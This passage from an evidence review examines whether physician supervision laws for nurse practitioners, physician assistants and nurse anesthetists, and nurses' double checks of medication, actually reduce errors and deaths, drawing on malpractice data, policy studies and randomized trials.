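It isn't obvious how the law could have saved so many lives. Dillender, Lo Sasso and colleagues found in *Occupational Licensing and the Healthcare Labor Market* (2022) that total NP employment didn't rise after states granted independence, although some NPs moved from hospitals to outpatient clinics. That move may have helped patients who had trouble getting care, and less paperwork may have given NPs more time for patients. Still, an effect this large needs more evidence.

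Statewide death rates are also a weak test of supervision, because they combine the effect of better access to care with the effect of any additional mistakes. Suppose independence saves 1,250 people in a state by getting them treated, and 50 others die of errors that a supervising physician would have caught. The state would have 1,200 fewer deaths, and a researcher would see only the improvement. A legislator may accept that trade, but the net figure doesn't show whether physicians were catching errors. Death rates also exclude nonfatal harm.

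*Nurse practitioner independence, health care utilization, and health outcomes* (Traczynski and Udalova, 2018) has the same problem. It found that independence led to more routine checkups, better care and fewer emergency visits by patients with conditions that good primary care can usually control. Emergency visits are a useful measure for asthma or diabetes, where poor care can quickly put someone in the hospital, but they would not reveal a cancer that an NP overlooks and another clinician finds two years later.

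In *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements*, Kleiner, Marier and colleagues (2016) found no evidence that stricter rules for nurse practitioners affected outcomes related to quality and safety. They mainly studied wages and prices, and found that stricter rules made a child's checkup more expensive. Their price data come from claims for well-child visits, which are among the least risky things a nurse practitioner does, so the data couldn't show much about difficult diagnoses.

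A few studies look only at patients whom NPs treated, which avoids mixing NPs' care with other clinicians'. Markowitz and Smith describe one by Kurtzman and colleagues in community health centers, which found that independence made no difference to how often NPs counseled smokers, treated depression or prescribed statins for high cholesterol. Another, by Smith (2022), found no effect on inappropriate antibiotics or unnecessary scans. These studies measure whether NPs do the right thing once they know what is wrong with the patient, so they would miss errors caused by a wrong diagnosis.

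Many other studies compare NPs with physicians directly. *The Quality of Care Provided by Advanced Practice Nurses*, a review for the Veterans Affairs health system, detected no differences in health status, quality of life, deaths or hospital stays, but concluded that the evidence couldn't rule them out. Even a precise finding of no difference would not show whether supervision helps, because physicians may have been checking the work of some of the NPs.

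### Why the studies disagree

Traczynski and Udalova found fewer emergency visits and Ahn found slightly more, although both studies used the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey. Traczynski and Udalova's result concerns patients with conditions that primary care can manage, while Ahn counted emergency visits of every kind and studied a later group of states. Ahn's increase is also small, at one or two extra visits a year per 100 people, so the two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

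The disagreement about opioids is more serious. Alexander and Schnell found that opioid prescriptions rose by about 4% when NPs could prescribe independently, though the increase was only marginally significant. According to Markowitz and Smith's summary, McMichael's earlier paper, *Occupational Licensing and the Opioid Crisis*, found that total opioid prescriptions fell under full practice authority, because physicians' prescriptions fell by more than NPs' rose.

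Part of the shift from physicians to NPs may be an artifact of how prescriptions are recorded. Alexander and Schnell point out that an NP who works under a physician may use a prescription pad with the physician's name on it. Once she is independent and has her own pad, her prescriptions appear under her name in the data, even if she prescribes exactly as before. This change in recording can't explain why the totals moved in opposite directions. Alexander and Schnell had only nine law changes in their prescription data, at a time when states were introducing many other rules to reduce opioid use, and they advise caution about this result.

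The conflicting classifications of state laws that McMichael and Markowitz tried to sort out affect these studies too. Markowitz and Smith, like Ahn, treat Utah as having granted full practice authority in 2016, but Dillender and colleagues write that the state was still trying to pass such a law in late 2021. Kentucky let NPs prescribe most drugs independently but not controlled ones, so Alexander and Schnell count it as a reform state, while Ahn counts it as a comparison state.

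These errors matter most when a study finds no effect. If a researcher counts a state as having dropped supervision when it hasn't, that state's unchanged results pull the average estimated effect toward zero, which makes both harms and benefits harder to detect.

### The COVID-19 waivers

In 2020 most of the states that still required supervision temporarily waived or relaxed their rules. These waivers look like an ideal test, because many states changed at once and for reasons that had little to do with nursing politics. McMichael used findings on opioid deaths to argue for making the waivers permanent, but those findings don't come from the waivers. An earlier version of McMichael's study covers deaths from 2005 to 2017. Markowitz and Smith's study and Ahn's both stop at 2019, partly to keep the pandemic out of their data.

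The waivers are a weak test of what happens when supervision ends. Few states kept strict rules throughout the pandemic, so there are few to compare against, and the pandemic itself changed who sought care and how many people died. The Massachusetts survey also suggests that some of the waivers changed little in practice.

Malpractice data were also slow to arrive. By the end of 2022, the data bank held 2,414 payments for physicians' care in 2019, but only 843 for care in 2020 and 270 for care in 2021. Payments typically arrive four years after the care, so many of those for care under the waivers would not have arrived until 2024 or later.

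## Do co-signature, on-site and ratio rules make a difference, taken one at a time?

Most of the nurse practitioner studies treat supervision as something a state either requires or doesn't. State laws on physician assistants (PAs) instead tend to have separate rules on signatures, physical presence, how many PAs a physician may supervise, and scope of practice. States have loosened these rules piece by piece, which in principle lets researchers study which of them matter.

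### Six rules for physician assistants

DePalma, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Medical Malpractice Payment Reports of Physician Assistants/Associates Related to State Practice Laws*, tried to answer this with malpractice payment reports, the same rough proxy for harm that the nurse practitioner studies used. For each state and year from 2010 to 2019, they coded each of six rules as 1 if the state had no such restriction and 0 if it had one in any form, and counted payment reports against PAs and against physicians. Their model includes a term for each state and a term for each year, so it works much like difference-in-differences, and it adjusts for malpractice law reforms, unemployment, poverty and income.

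The table shows how reports changed when states did not have each rule, with 95% confidence intervals for the significant results. For example, the coefficient for dropping co-signature was β = 0.150, which means a 16.2% increase in reports (e^0.150 = 1.162).

| Rule absent | Reports against PAs | Reports against physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Physician co-signs charts | +16.2% (+0.1% to +35%) | Fall, not quite significant (p = 0.058) |
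| Physician on site, nearby or meeting in person | No significant change | No significant change |
| Cap on PAs per physician | No significant change | −14.7% (−27% to −1%) |
| Law defines the relationship as supervision | No significant change | −25.5% (−41% to −5%) |
| PA limited to the physician's own scope of practice | −58.3% (−69% to −41%) | −21.8% (−33% to −9%) |
| State, not the practice, sets the PA's scope | No significant change | No significant change |

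States that had dropped at least four of the six restrictions did not differ significantly from the rest in PA payment reports, which is mildly reassuring about loosening in general. But this doesn't show whether any single rule makes a difference, because a state could keep its co-signature rule and still count as permissive, and a harmful change could cancel out a helpful one.

Three of the four researchers worked for AAPA, the PA association, which campaigns for reforms like these. The article lists "None" under other disclosures. AAPA announced in *New Study Published in Journal of Medical Regulation Affirms Removing Barriers* (2024) that almost all the reforms reduced payments for PAs and physicians, and left out the co-signature result. But for PAs, only one of the six reforms was associated with a significant reduction. Still, DePalma and colleagues published a finding that AAPA can't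 have welcomed, which is a reason to take it seriously.

### Is the co-signature result real?

The co-signature result only just reaches significance (p = 0.048), and it is one of 12 in the table. If none of the rules had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 46% (1 − 0.95^12). The usual strict correction for 12 tests would lower the threshold to about 0.004, far below 0.048.

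But luck can't explain the whole table, because five of the 12 results are significant and chance alone would produce fewer than one. Some of the other effects are too large to believe. Letting PAs work outside their physician's specialty seems very unlikely to more than halve the payments for their errors. The physician results are also odd because, as DePalma and colleagues note, PA laws are unlikely to affect physicians who don't work with PAs. If half of a state's physicians worked with PAs, a 25% fall among all physicians would require a 50% fall in that half. More likely, the states that changed these rules differed from the others in ways the model doesn't capture, and those differences could easily produce a spurious 16% effect too.

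The coding of co-signature is also crude. States counted as having the rule whether they required a physician to sign every chart or only a few charts by new PAs. Pennsylvania's 2014 reform, which replaced countersigning of every chart with review of a selection, must have removed a great many signatures but presumably would not count as a change, whereas dropping a requirement to sign 10% of charts would. Physicians may also have to co-sign for billing reasons where state law doesn't require it, and the researchers had no data on whether anyone followed the rules.

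### Three explanations for the increase

If the increase is real, the explanation that matters most for patients is that physicians had been catching errors while co-signing, and those errors now got through. For this to raise payments by 16.2%, physicians must have been preventing about 14% of the errors that would otherwise have led to payments (1 − 1/1.162 = 0.139). A physician who read every chart and caught one such error in seven would prevent that share.

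Most co-signature rules required far less. According to AAPA, the few states that still required co-signature in 2019 typically required it for 10% of charts. If a physician caught every error in a random tenth of the charts, the review would avert 10% of errors, and ending it would raise payments by 11%. If the physician caught half of those errors, ending the review would raise payments by about 5%. Both increases lie within the study's confidence interval. Losing this review could therefore explain the effect, but probably not one as large as 16%, unless physicians were choosing the riskiest charts or the result depends on states that required many more signatures.

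A second possibility is that PAs were doing more of the work. The model scales payments by the state's population, not by its number of PAs. If a state drops co-signature and practices respond by hiring 16% more PAs than they otherwise would have, payments per resident rise by 16% even though each PA is as safe as before. Payments also rise if existing PAs see more patients because they no longer wait for signatures. DePalma and colleagues chose population because the rules can change how many PAs a state has. That is sensible for estimating total payments, but it can't show whether an individual PA's care got worse. The researchers had data on how many PAs each state employed, so they could also have reported payments per PA.

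DePalma and colleagues favor a third explanation, that blame shifts from physicians to PAs. A physician who signs a chart is an obvious person to hold responsible for it, and without the signature more of the payments may go on the record of the PA who gave the care. In *Medical Liability Implications of Modernized PA Practice* (2019), AAPA similarly advertises that ending the legal tie between PAs and physicians reduces physicians' liability. A PA who is sued usually has a physician as a co-defendant. *A description of medical malpractice claims involving advanced practice providers* (2020) examined 54,772 closed claims and found only 26 in which a PA was a defendant without a physician or an advanced practice nurse.

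The fall in physicians' reports is too large to fit this explanation. Brock, Nicholson and Hooker (2017), in *Physician Assistant and Nurse Practitioner Malpractice Trends*, found between 1.4 and 2.4 payment reports a year per 1,000 PAs, and between 11.2 and 19.0 per 1,000 physicians. At rates of 2 and 15 per 1,000, a state with 2,000 PAs and 15,000 physicians would have 4 PA reports and 225 physician reports a year. A 16.2% increase for PAs would add 0.65 reports. Even if that whole increase had moved from physicians, their reports would fall by only 0.3%, which no study of this kind could detect. Judging by the margins of error on the other physician results, a fall with a p-value of 0.058 must be at least about 13%, which in this example is about 29 reports, compared with the 0.65 that PAs gained.

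So the physician trend mostly reflects something else. Some blame may still have shifted, but a review of case law that DePalma and colleagues cite when discussing their study's limitations weakens their case. It found that courts generally assign liability for a PA's acts to the PA, even when a supervising physician is also liable. If PAs were already held liable, ending co-signature would have shifted less blame to them.

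The effect is small when measured in malpractice payments. Given these rates, a 16.2% increase would mean 0.2 to 0.4 additional payments a year per 1,000 PAs if the number of PAs stayed the same. Most errors never lead to a payment, so the effect on patients could be larger.

### Presence, ratios and scope

Rules on where the physician must be, or on meeting in person, made no significant difference to the total number of reports against PAs or physicians. Payments for temporary injuries by PAs were about 27% higher in states with no such rule, though (β = 0.24, p < 0.05). A nearby physician might prevent such injuries by looking at a wound or correcting a dose before the patient goes home. But this result is no stronger than the one for co-signature, and it is one of 18 tests the researchers added to the six on PA totals by splitting PA payments into temporary injuries, permanent injuries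 and deaths.

The rules on signing charts and being on site were the only ones whose absence went with more PA payments of any kind, but with two borderline results out of 24, this could easily be a coincidence. These rules also bring a physician closest to the work, so the results are what one would expect if review and presence did some good.

The study found no evidence that caps protect patients from PAs' errors. But a cap can affect only practices that would otherwise exceed it, so a practice with two PAs per physician will not change when its state raises the limit from four to eight. The study coded only whether a cap existed, so it can't show what happens to patients when one physician supervises ten PAs.

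Only the scope rule has an association with PA payments that is too strong to put down to multiple testing. Where PAs could work outside their physician's scope, payments for permanent injuries were 68% lower and payments for deaths 50% lower. Flexible arrangements may lead to more meaningful collaboration, as DePalma and colleagues suggest, but collaboration would have to improve enormously to prevent half the deaths that lead to payments.

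### Both sides dislike the mandatory signature

AAPA opposes mandatory co-signature partly because it wants chart review to be flexible. A physician who is new to a team may want to read some charts at first, and a PA with a complex patient may ask a physician to read the note, but neither needs a law to do so. AAPA points out that the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, lets each hospital decide which entries need a second signature.

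AAPA's evidence on safety is weaker. It cites the low rate of malpractice payments for PAs, but PAs earned that record largely while working under physicians, who may also have handled the riskier patients. It also cites an insurance study in which teams of PAs and physicians faced less malpractice litigation than physicians alone, but that finding, if anything, supports keeping physicians involved.

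The American College of Emergency Physicians (ACEP) wants much more supervision than AAPA does, but it also places little value on signatures. ACEP's *Guidelines Regarding the Role of Physician Assistants and Nurse Practitioners* (2026) call for an on-site emergency physician who has a real-time opportunity to take part in the care of any patient a PA or nurse practitioner sees. While care is under way, the physician must examine the patient, discuss the case or review it, and chooses among these based on the patient and the PA or nurse practitioner. ACEP does not accept supervision by a physician who is off site or merely available.

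ACEP doesn't count reading the chart later as supervision, though it calls this "an important quality assurance activity". It believes physicians shouldn't have to sign a chart unless they had a chance to be involved in the patient's care at the time. If a state or hospital requires a signature anyway, ACEP wants a clear note in the chart that the physician was not actively involved.

This is a professional body's opinion, and emergency physicians have an interest in rules that require emergency physicians. But the distinction is sound, especially in an emergency department, where a problem found the next morning is often found too late. It also means evidence against co-signature rules is not evidence against supervision as ACEP defines it. The 2023 study didn't test ACEP's standard. The closest rule it coded was the one on presence, which a physician could satisfy by being in the next room.

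### Nurse anesthetists and the Medicare opt-out

Anesthesia is another test of a single rule. Medicare requires hospitals to have a physician supervise nurse anesthetists, but that physician can be the surgeon, who is operating at the same time. Since November 2001, governors have been able to opt their states out by letter after consulting the state's medical and nursing boards. *Ohio Opts Out of Physician Supervision for CRNAs* (2026), a release from the nurse anesthetists' association (AANA), reports that on July 10, 2026, Ohio became the 27th state to opt out.

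The best-known study is *No Harm Found When Nurse Anesthetists Work Without Supervision By Physicians* (Dulisse and Cromwell, 2010). They used 481,440 hospital stays from a 5% sample of Medicare patients between 1999 and 2005. By 2005, 14 states had opted out. They compared rates of death in the hospital and seven kinds of complication, adjusting for age, sex, race and the difficulty of the procedure. The table gives the odds of each outcome in the opt-out states, relative to an anesthesiologist working alone in a state that never opted out.

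| Who gave the anesthesia | Death, before opt-out | Death, after | Complication, before | Complication, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse anesthetist, no anesthesiologist | 0.651 | 0.689 | 0.798 | 0.813 |
| Anesthesiologist alone | 0.797 | 0.788 | 0.824 | 0.818 |
| Both together | 0.708 | 0.565 | 0.927 | 0.903 |

None of the changes in deaths after opting out was statistically significant. Dulisse and Cromwell concluded that Medicare should drop the requirement everywhere.

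Dulisse and Cromwell's data show why their study is a poor test of supervision. Between 1999 and 2005, the share of operations in which a nurse anesthetist worked without an anesthesiologist rose from 17.6% to 22.5% in the opt-out states, and from 7.0% to 12.0% in the others. Both rose by about five percentage points, so opting out seems to have had no effect on who gave the anesthesia. Surgeons were also present throughout, and Dulisse and Cromwell note that they largely defer to the anesthetist, whatever the rule. The study is good evidence that the federal requirement had little effect, but much weaker evidence that nurse anesthetists can safely work without physician supervision, as its title suggests.

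The American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) had other objections. In Becker's ASC's *ASA President Offers 6 Observations on Study of CRNAs as Sole Provider*, Alexander Hannenberg argued that the billing code the study relied on exaggerates how often nurse anesthetists work alone. A later study described in ASA's *Summary of research studies comparing anesthesia professionals* (2016) supports this, finding that 47.5% of 538 hospitals that used only that code had affiliated anesthesiologists. Hannenberg also noted that anesthesiologists treat sicker patients, so nurse anesthetists ought to have better results. In its summary, ASA also points out that the nurse anesthetists' association paid for Dulisse and Cromwell's research.

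Hannenberg points out that the study could not have detected a change in deaths caused by anesthesia. Anesthesia causes roughly one death per 200,000 to 300,000 uses, so the study's 481,440 cases would contain about two such deaths, among thousands from other causes.

But Hannenberg also cites a 2000 study of Medicare patients in Pennsylvania by Silber and colleagues, which by ASA's account found 2.5 additional deaths per 1,000 operations when no anesthesiologist directed the care. At that rate, 481,440 operations without an anesthesiologist would mean about 1,200 additional deaths, not two. The two points are compatible only if anesthesiologists mostly save patients from complications that anesthesia didn't cause. If they do, overall mortality is the right measure, but Dulisse and Cromwell's sample is still too small. Their figures imply about 6,000 operations by nurse anesthetists without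 an anesthesiologist after a state opted out, with perhaps 130 deaths. Silber's rate would account for 15 of those deaths, and chance alone could easily move the total by 11 in either direction.

Later research mostly confirms that opting out of the federal supervision requirement changes little. Baird, O'Donnell and Martsolf (2020), in *Effects of Opting-Out from Federal Nurse Anesthetists' Supervision Requirements*, found that anesthesiologists in California spent no less time supervising nurse anesthetists after the state opted out in 2009. Munnich, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Provider turf wars and Medicare payment rules*, found that after nurse anesthetists gained independence, anesthesiologists' billing for supervision fell by only 3% and the use of nurse anesthetists didn't rise.

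*Assessing the impact of state "opt-out" policy* (Schneider, Ohsfeldt and colleagues, 2017) studied states that opted out of Medicare's requirement that physicians supervise nurse anesthetists. It found no significant change in the number of inpatient operations, but costs per surgical stay were about 8.7%, or $1,815, higher after states opted out. One of the researchers worked for the American Society of Anesthesiologists. An increase that large is hard to explain if anesthesia staffing barely changed, so it probably reflects other differences between the states.

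The largest safety study is by Negrusa and colleagues. *Effect of practice restriction, physician supervision on anesthesia patient safety* (Mathias, 2016) reports that it covered 5.7 million anesthesia cases and found that the odds of a complication depended on the patient and the procedure, but not on state law or who gave the anesthesia. However, anesthesiologists may have treated sicker patients in ways the data didn't record. An earlier Cochrane review, *Physician anaesthetists versus nurse anaesthetists for surgical patients* (Lewis, Nicholson and colleagues, 2014), found six non-randomized studies with 1.56 million patients and drew no conclusion about whether either profession was safer.

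Beck (2026), in *Opt-out states and physician-led anesthesia care explained*, writes that opting out does so little because it removes only the federal rule. Nearly all states have their own requirements for physician involvement, under names such as collaboration or direction. In Ohio, for example, nurse anesthetists no longer need supervision, but state law requires them to work in collaboration with a physician, dentist or podiatrist.

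Beck, who chairs ASA's task force on state advocacy, also describes a hospital where practice did change. Doctors Medical Center in Modesto, California, let nurse anesthetists diagnose and treat patients without a physician's order, which was outside their legal scope. In 2024 inspectors found that one patient had been seriously harmed and three others had been put at risk of serious harm. We can't tell from one hospital how often this happens, and its failures included poor vetting of staff as well as missing physician orders. But the statewide studies include few hospitals that changed this much, so harm at any that did would barely affect the averages.

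## Does closer supervision or a second check reduce errors when it is carried out?

Studies of supervision laws rarely measure how much supervision takes place. Other researchers have introduced or observed closer supervision or a second check, and then counted errors or deaths. Most of this work concerns doctors in training and hospital nurses, not NPs and PAs.

### Closer supervision of doctors in training

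In US teaching hospitals, residents (doctors in training, called interns in their first year) treat patients under a fully qualified attending physician. Finn and colleagues (2018) tested the effect of closer supervision over nine months at a large academic hospital. Twenty-two attending physicians each worked under two arrangements, in random order. Under standard supervision, they were available but did not join the residents' work rounds. Under closer supervision, they joined the rounds for patients already in the hospital. According to Becker's Hospital Review, 188 residents took part.

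The trial covered 1,259 patients and 5,772 patient-days. There were 107.6 medical errors per 1,000 patient-days under standard supervision and 91.1 under closer supervision, which is 15% fewer (p = 0.21). If closer supervision made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about one time in five, so the trial doesn't show a benefit.

The result doesn't rule out a reduction in errors either. The 95% confidence intervals for the two error rates were 85.8 to 133.7 and 76.9 to 104.0. If the two groups are treated as independent, the true effect could be anything from about 35% fewer errors, which most hospitals would welcome, to 11% more.

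The trial also compared more supervision with less, and residents in both groups could ask an attending physician for help. Supervision differed only for patients already admitted. The results therefore don't show what a supervisor adds when a resident first diagnoses a patient, or what would happen if residents had nobody to ask.

Rounds took no longer with the attending physician present, but interns spoke for 55 minutes instead of 64, and fewer of them felt autonomous (72% versus 91%). Interns who talk less may also raise fewer doubts, which could offset some of the benefit. Ciarkowski, a hospital physician who summarized the trial for colleagues, cautions that it was run at a single center whose program emphasizes resident autonomy. Residents elsewhere might need the supervision more.

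A larger trial, *A Randomized Trial of Nighttime Physician Staffing in an Intensive Care Unit* (Kerlin, Small and colleagues, 2013), randomly assigned weeks over one year at a Philadelphia hospital to one of two staffing arrangements. In some weeks, an intensivist (a specialist in intensive care) was in the unit all night with the residents. In the others, the residents could phone an intensivist at home.

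On a typical night, the intensivists on site evaluated four new patients and two existing ones. But of the 820 patients admitted when one was on site, 19% died in the unit, compared with 18% of the 778 others (relative risk 1.07, 95% confidence interval 0.90 to 1.28). Patients didn't leave the unit sooner. Kerlin and colleagues also found no benefit for the sickest patients or in the months when the residents were least experienced.

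This is better evidence against a large benefit than the trial by Finn and colleagues, though the interval still allows for 10% fewer deaths, or nearly two fewer per 100 patients. Both groups again had supervision. Even without an intensivist on site, the hospital expected residents to discuss every new admission and every crisis with a senior colleague within an hour, which is far more contact than many NPs have with their supervising physicians.

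An extra supervisor may add little when a unit already has several. Kerlin and colleagues cite an observational study of 49 intensive care units that fits this explanation. Having an intensivist at night was associated with lower death rates in the 22 units where intensivists didn't routinely care for patients during the day, but made no difference in the 27 where they were always involved by day. The units may have differed in other ways, but it makes sense that the first layer of supervision would matter more than the second.

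Reviews that cover a wider range of supervision are more favorable, but rest on weaker studies. *The effect of clinical supervision on patient and residency education outcomes* (2013), an independent appraisal of a review of trainee supervision, reports that closer supervision was associated with better results for patients and training, but cautions that the review might have missed relevant studies and that those it included were of limited quality. Snowdon, Leggat and Taylor (2017), in *Does clinical supervision of healthcare professionals improve effectiveness of care*, treat the benefit to patient safety as already shown, which seems too confident given that appraisal.

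The clearest gains come from poorer countries. *The effectiveness of supervision strategies to improve health care provider practices* analyzed 81 studies from 36 low- and middle-income countries, with measures such as the percentage of patients who received correct treatment. Among professional staff such as nurses and physicians, routine supervision improved these measures by a median of 10.7 percentage points compared with controls. Audit with feedback, in which clinicians learn how well they have been doing, improved them by 10.1 points. Much of the gain from feedback probably came from clinicians treating later patients better.

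Even close supervision doesn't necessarily bring a trainee's work up to the supervisor's standard. *Primary anesthesia provider characteristics and risk factors for intraoperative medication errors* found markedly more drug errors when a supervised trainee gave the anesthesia than when an attending anesthesiologist did. The study relied on staff to report errors, and they may be more likely to do so when a second person is in the room. It also included no unsupervised trainees, so we can't tell how many errors the supervisors prevented.

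### When a second nurse checks the drug

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a drug before a patient gets it. This check is simpler than supervising a clinician, and observers can see whether it happens.

How the second nurse checks may matter a great deal. In an independent check, she works from the original order without knowing her colleague's result, and the two then compare. In a primed check, she knows that result beforehand. *Independent Double Checks*, guidance from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, describes a nurse who holds up a syringe, tells a colleague that it contains five units of insulin, and asks for a check. The colleague is then likely to see five units even if the syringe holds a different amount. A physician who co-signs a chart is also doing a primed check, because the chart presents the diagnosis along with the evidence.

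Johanna Westbrook and colleagues watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 children at a hospital in Sydney. The hospital's policy required independent checks for most drugs and explained in detail how to do them. Of the 3,563 doses that required an independent check, 36 (1.0%) got one. Another 3,296 (92.5%) got a primed check, in which the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, and 231 (6.5%) got an incomplete check or none. An audit of signatures would have shown high compliance because it could not have distinguished primed checks from independent ones.

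The study compared error rates for doses with and without a completed check of either kind, and adjusted the odds ratios for differences between the nurses, patients and circumstances.

| Hospital policy | Share double-checked | Errors per 100 doses, checked | Errors per 100 doses, not checked | Odds ratio (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check required | 93.5% | 72 | 71 | 0.89 (0.65 to 1.21) |
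| Check optional | 26.4% | 29 | 37 | 0.71 (0.54 to 0.95) |

The error rates are high because the researchers counted any departure from the doctor's order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except errors in timing. Many of these errors were probably harmless.

Where the hospital required a check, carrying it out made no detectable difference to errors. This is almost no evidence about independent checks, because there were only 36 of them. It is also fairly weak evidence about primed checks, because the comparison group had just 231 doses and nurses may have skipped the check when they thought a dose was safe.

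The optional checks were associated with fewer errors, even though only seven of the 416 were independent, so priming can't be the whole reason that the required checks seemed to achieve nothing. Perhaps nurses pay more attention to a check when one of them has asked for it because she is unsure. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask. But nurses also asked more often when they weren't doing two tasks at once, and the adjustment may not have fully removed the effect of those calmer conditions.

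*Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) argues that hospitals should stop requiring double checks and let nurses decide when they need one. It cites a children's intensive care unit in the United States that made this change. Konwinski and colleagues followed 4,417 patients there over 40 months and found no significant change in reported drug errors, deaths or length of stay. A single check took 1.9 minutes, compared with 9.7 for a double check. The result on errors is less reassuring than it sounds, because errors that nobody notices go unreported, and one nurse is less likely to notice an error than two.

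An older comparison did favor double checks. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* describes a study that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 drugs given with a double check and 2.98 with a single check. That is 29% fewer errors, but it takes about 1,160 double checks to avoid one. At the 6.4 minutes a check took in Sydney, avoiding one error would take about 124 hours of a second nurse's time, which could be worthwhile for chemotherapy but surely not for vitamins.

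We don't know whether double-checking as hospitals practice it reduces errors. Koyama and colleagues concluded this in their review, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019). They found only three good-quality studies, and only one linked double checks to fewer errors.

### How much can an independent check add?

If one reviewer notices a share *s* of errors, and a second reviewer is equally good and misses errors independently of the first, together they notice

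**1 − (1 − s)²**

For example, two reviewers who each catch half of the errors would together catch 75%.

Westbrook's team planted errors in a simulation where 82 nurses from two children's hospitals prepared and gave drugs, sometimes alone and sometimes in pairs who had to check independently. Nurses working alone caught 66.3% of the errors and pairs caught 77.7%. The pairs missed about a third fewer errors but took five minutes longer on each set of drugs.

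If two nurses each catch 66.3% of errors and check independently, together they should catch 88.6%. The actual pairs achieved only about half of that gain. One reason seems to be social loafing, in which people try less hard when they share a task. Nurses with less than five years' experience caught 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers. A second check didn't help them. They caught 73.0% of errors alone and 67.0% in pairs, a difference that could be due to chance. More experienced nurses caught 63.2% alone and 82.5% in pairs.

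Westbrook's article leaves out the trial's overall improvement. It reports that nurses were 10% less likely to find the planted errors when working in pairs, but that figure seems to describe how each nurse performed as the first checker, not what the pair caught together. The trial is better evidence for independent checks than the article suggests. But nurses told the researchers that such checks weren't feasible on a busy ward, and the observations in Sydney support that view.

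Pairs may also miss more errors than the formula predicts because the same thing can mislead both people. ISMP distinguishes slips that originate with one person, such as a miscalculated dose, from errors caused by something in the surroundings, such as a badly designed label. A second nurse will rarely make the same arithmetic slip but can easily misread the same label.

### Volume, speed and rare errors

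When people are busy, they check less often and less thoroughly, so they catch fewer errors. Zhao, Liu and colleagues reviewed 14 studies in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (2026) and found that nurses skipped checks because of interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms, or having no second nurse nearby. Some deliberately skipped them for drugs they considered low-risk.

A completed check can leave out most of what it is supposed to cover. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation of giving opioid drugs, participants performed a median of one of the seven steps in the double check. Fewer than half checked the dose, which was the most common step. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* looked at checking under much greater time pressure. Nurses could still have caught 29 errors at the double check, but all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14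 of these cases, the nurses discussed the step that was wrong and didn't notice the problem.

Research in pharmacies shows that high volume doesn't always have this effect. In a 2001 study by Grasha and colleagues, described by ISMP, checkers caught 95% of the errors planted in medication carts and sample orders, regardless of workload or time on shift. A 1998 study of pharmacy dispensing also found that an independent check caught 95% of errors, cutting the error rate from 5% to 0.25%. These checkers had the well-defined task of comparing a drug with a written order, whereas a physician reading a chart for a missed diagnosis has no written answer to check against.

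ISMP uses the 95% figure to argue that double-checking could cut an error rate from 10% to 0.5%. That is too optimistic as a general estimate. In the other studies ISMP lists, second checks caught 58% of drug errors in anesthesia and 33% of dosing errors in a simulated emergency.

Simulations may also make checkers look better than they are, because simulated errors are so common. Westbrook's trial had 640 opportunities to detect an error in 1,160 doses. A nurse who finds several errors in an hour knows to keep looking. At the older study's rate of 2.98 errors per 1,000 doses, a nurse who checked 20 doses a day would encounter an error about once every 17 days. ISMP warns that people come to check out of habit and stop looking once the first thing they see appears correct. This probably gets worse when almost everything is correct.

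The most serious errors in a PA's charts may be far rarer. Brock and colleagues found roughly two malpractice payments a year per 1,000 PAs. At that rate, a physician who supervised four PAs would see an error that led to a payment about once every 125 years. Serious errors are more common than payments, but a supervisor could still read charts for an entire career and get very little practice at spotting them.

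### When checking works

The strongest evidence in favor of a second look comes from six emergency departments in France. In *Effect of Systematic Physician Cross-checking on Reducing Adverse Events* (2018), emergency physicians met three times a day during randomly assigned periods to briefly present cases to each other and give feedback. Reviewers who didn't know which group each patient was in then looked for errors.

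Of the 840 patients treated during the cross-checking periods, 54 (6.4%) had an adverse event, counting near misses, compared with 90 (10.7%) of the 840 treated as usual. That is a 40% relative reduction (95% confidence interval 12% to 59%), or one event avoided for every 24 patients. Most of the improvement was in near misses. Serious preventable events fell by 29%, but the confidence interval ran from a 57% fall to an 18% rise.

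These checks weren't independent, because the second physician heard the case from the first. But the patient was still in the department, so there was time to act on the advice. The physicians also had to discuss the case instead of just signing off on it, and explaining a case aloud may reveal gaps in the speaker's reasoning. This is close to the real-time discussion that ACEP accepts as supervision, although here the two physicians were peers.

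Checkers also catch many more errors when they know exactly what to look for. ISMP cites a 2010 simulation in which a second nurse used a checklist to look for drugs meant for another patient. Nurses caught 15% of these errors with a general checklist and 80% with one that included a step to verify the patient's identity.

How much a second check helps also depends on the kind of error. In *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018), emergency and intensive care nurses treated a simulated patient. According to ISMP, a double check raised detection of a wrong vial from 54% to 100%, but detection of a wrong weight-based dose only from 9% to 33%. A nurse can spot a wrong vial by reading the label, but has to redo the calculation to find a wrong dose. In some pairs, the second nurse made things worse by wrongly reassuring a colleague who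 had doubts.

ISMP recommends saving independent checks for a few high-risk drugs and tasks, so that staff have time to do them properly. This seems sensible, and the results for optional checks in Sydney somewhat support it. But *Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of Italian units, found that those that double-checked the preparation of only high-alert drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors, compared with units that checked every drug. However, units with no double checks didn't report significantly more errors than those that checked every drug. Selective checks are unlikely to be worse than none, so units had probably introduced them because they already had more errors or were more willing to report them.

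ISMP considers barcode scanning more reliable than a second nurse for confirming the drug, dose and patient, and would use the nurse to catch problems such as a wrongly programmed pump or mixed-up infusion lines. It also advises hospitals to look at what other staff already check. In its example, a cancer patient's body surface area determines the chemotherapy dose. The prescriber calculates it, the electronic record recalculates it, a nurse practitioner confirms it and several pharmacists check it again, but nobody verifies that the chemotherapy is for the right day of the treatment cycle.

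## Why might repealing supervision change so little?

A second look by another clinician sometimes catches errors, yet harm has not clearly risen in states that stopped requiring physicians to supervise NPs. NPs don't always do the work as well as physicians, so the simplest explanation, that supervisors have little to correct, doesn't always hold. The best evidence for this comes from emergency departments in the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), the federal health system for military veterans.

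### NPs and physicians in the emergency department

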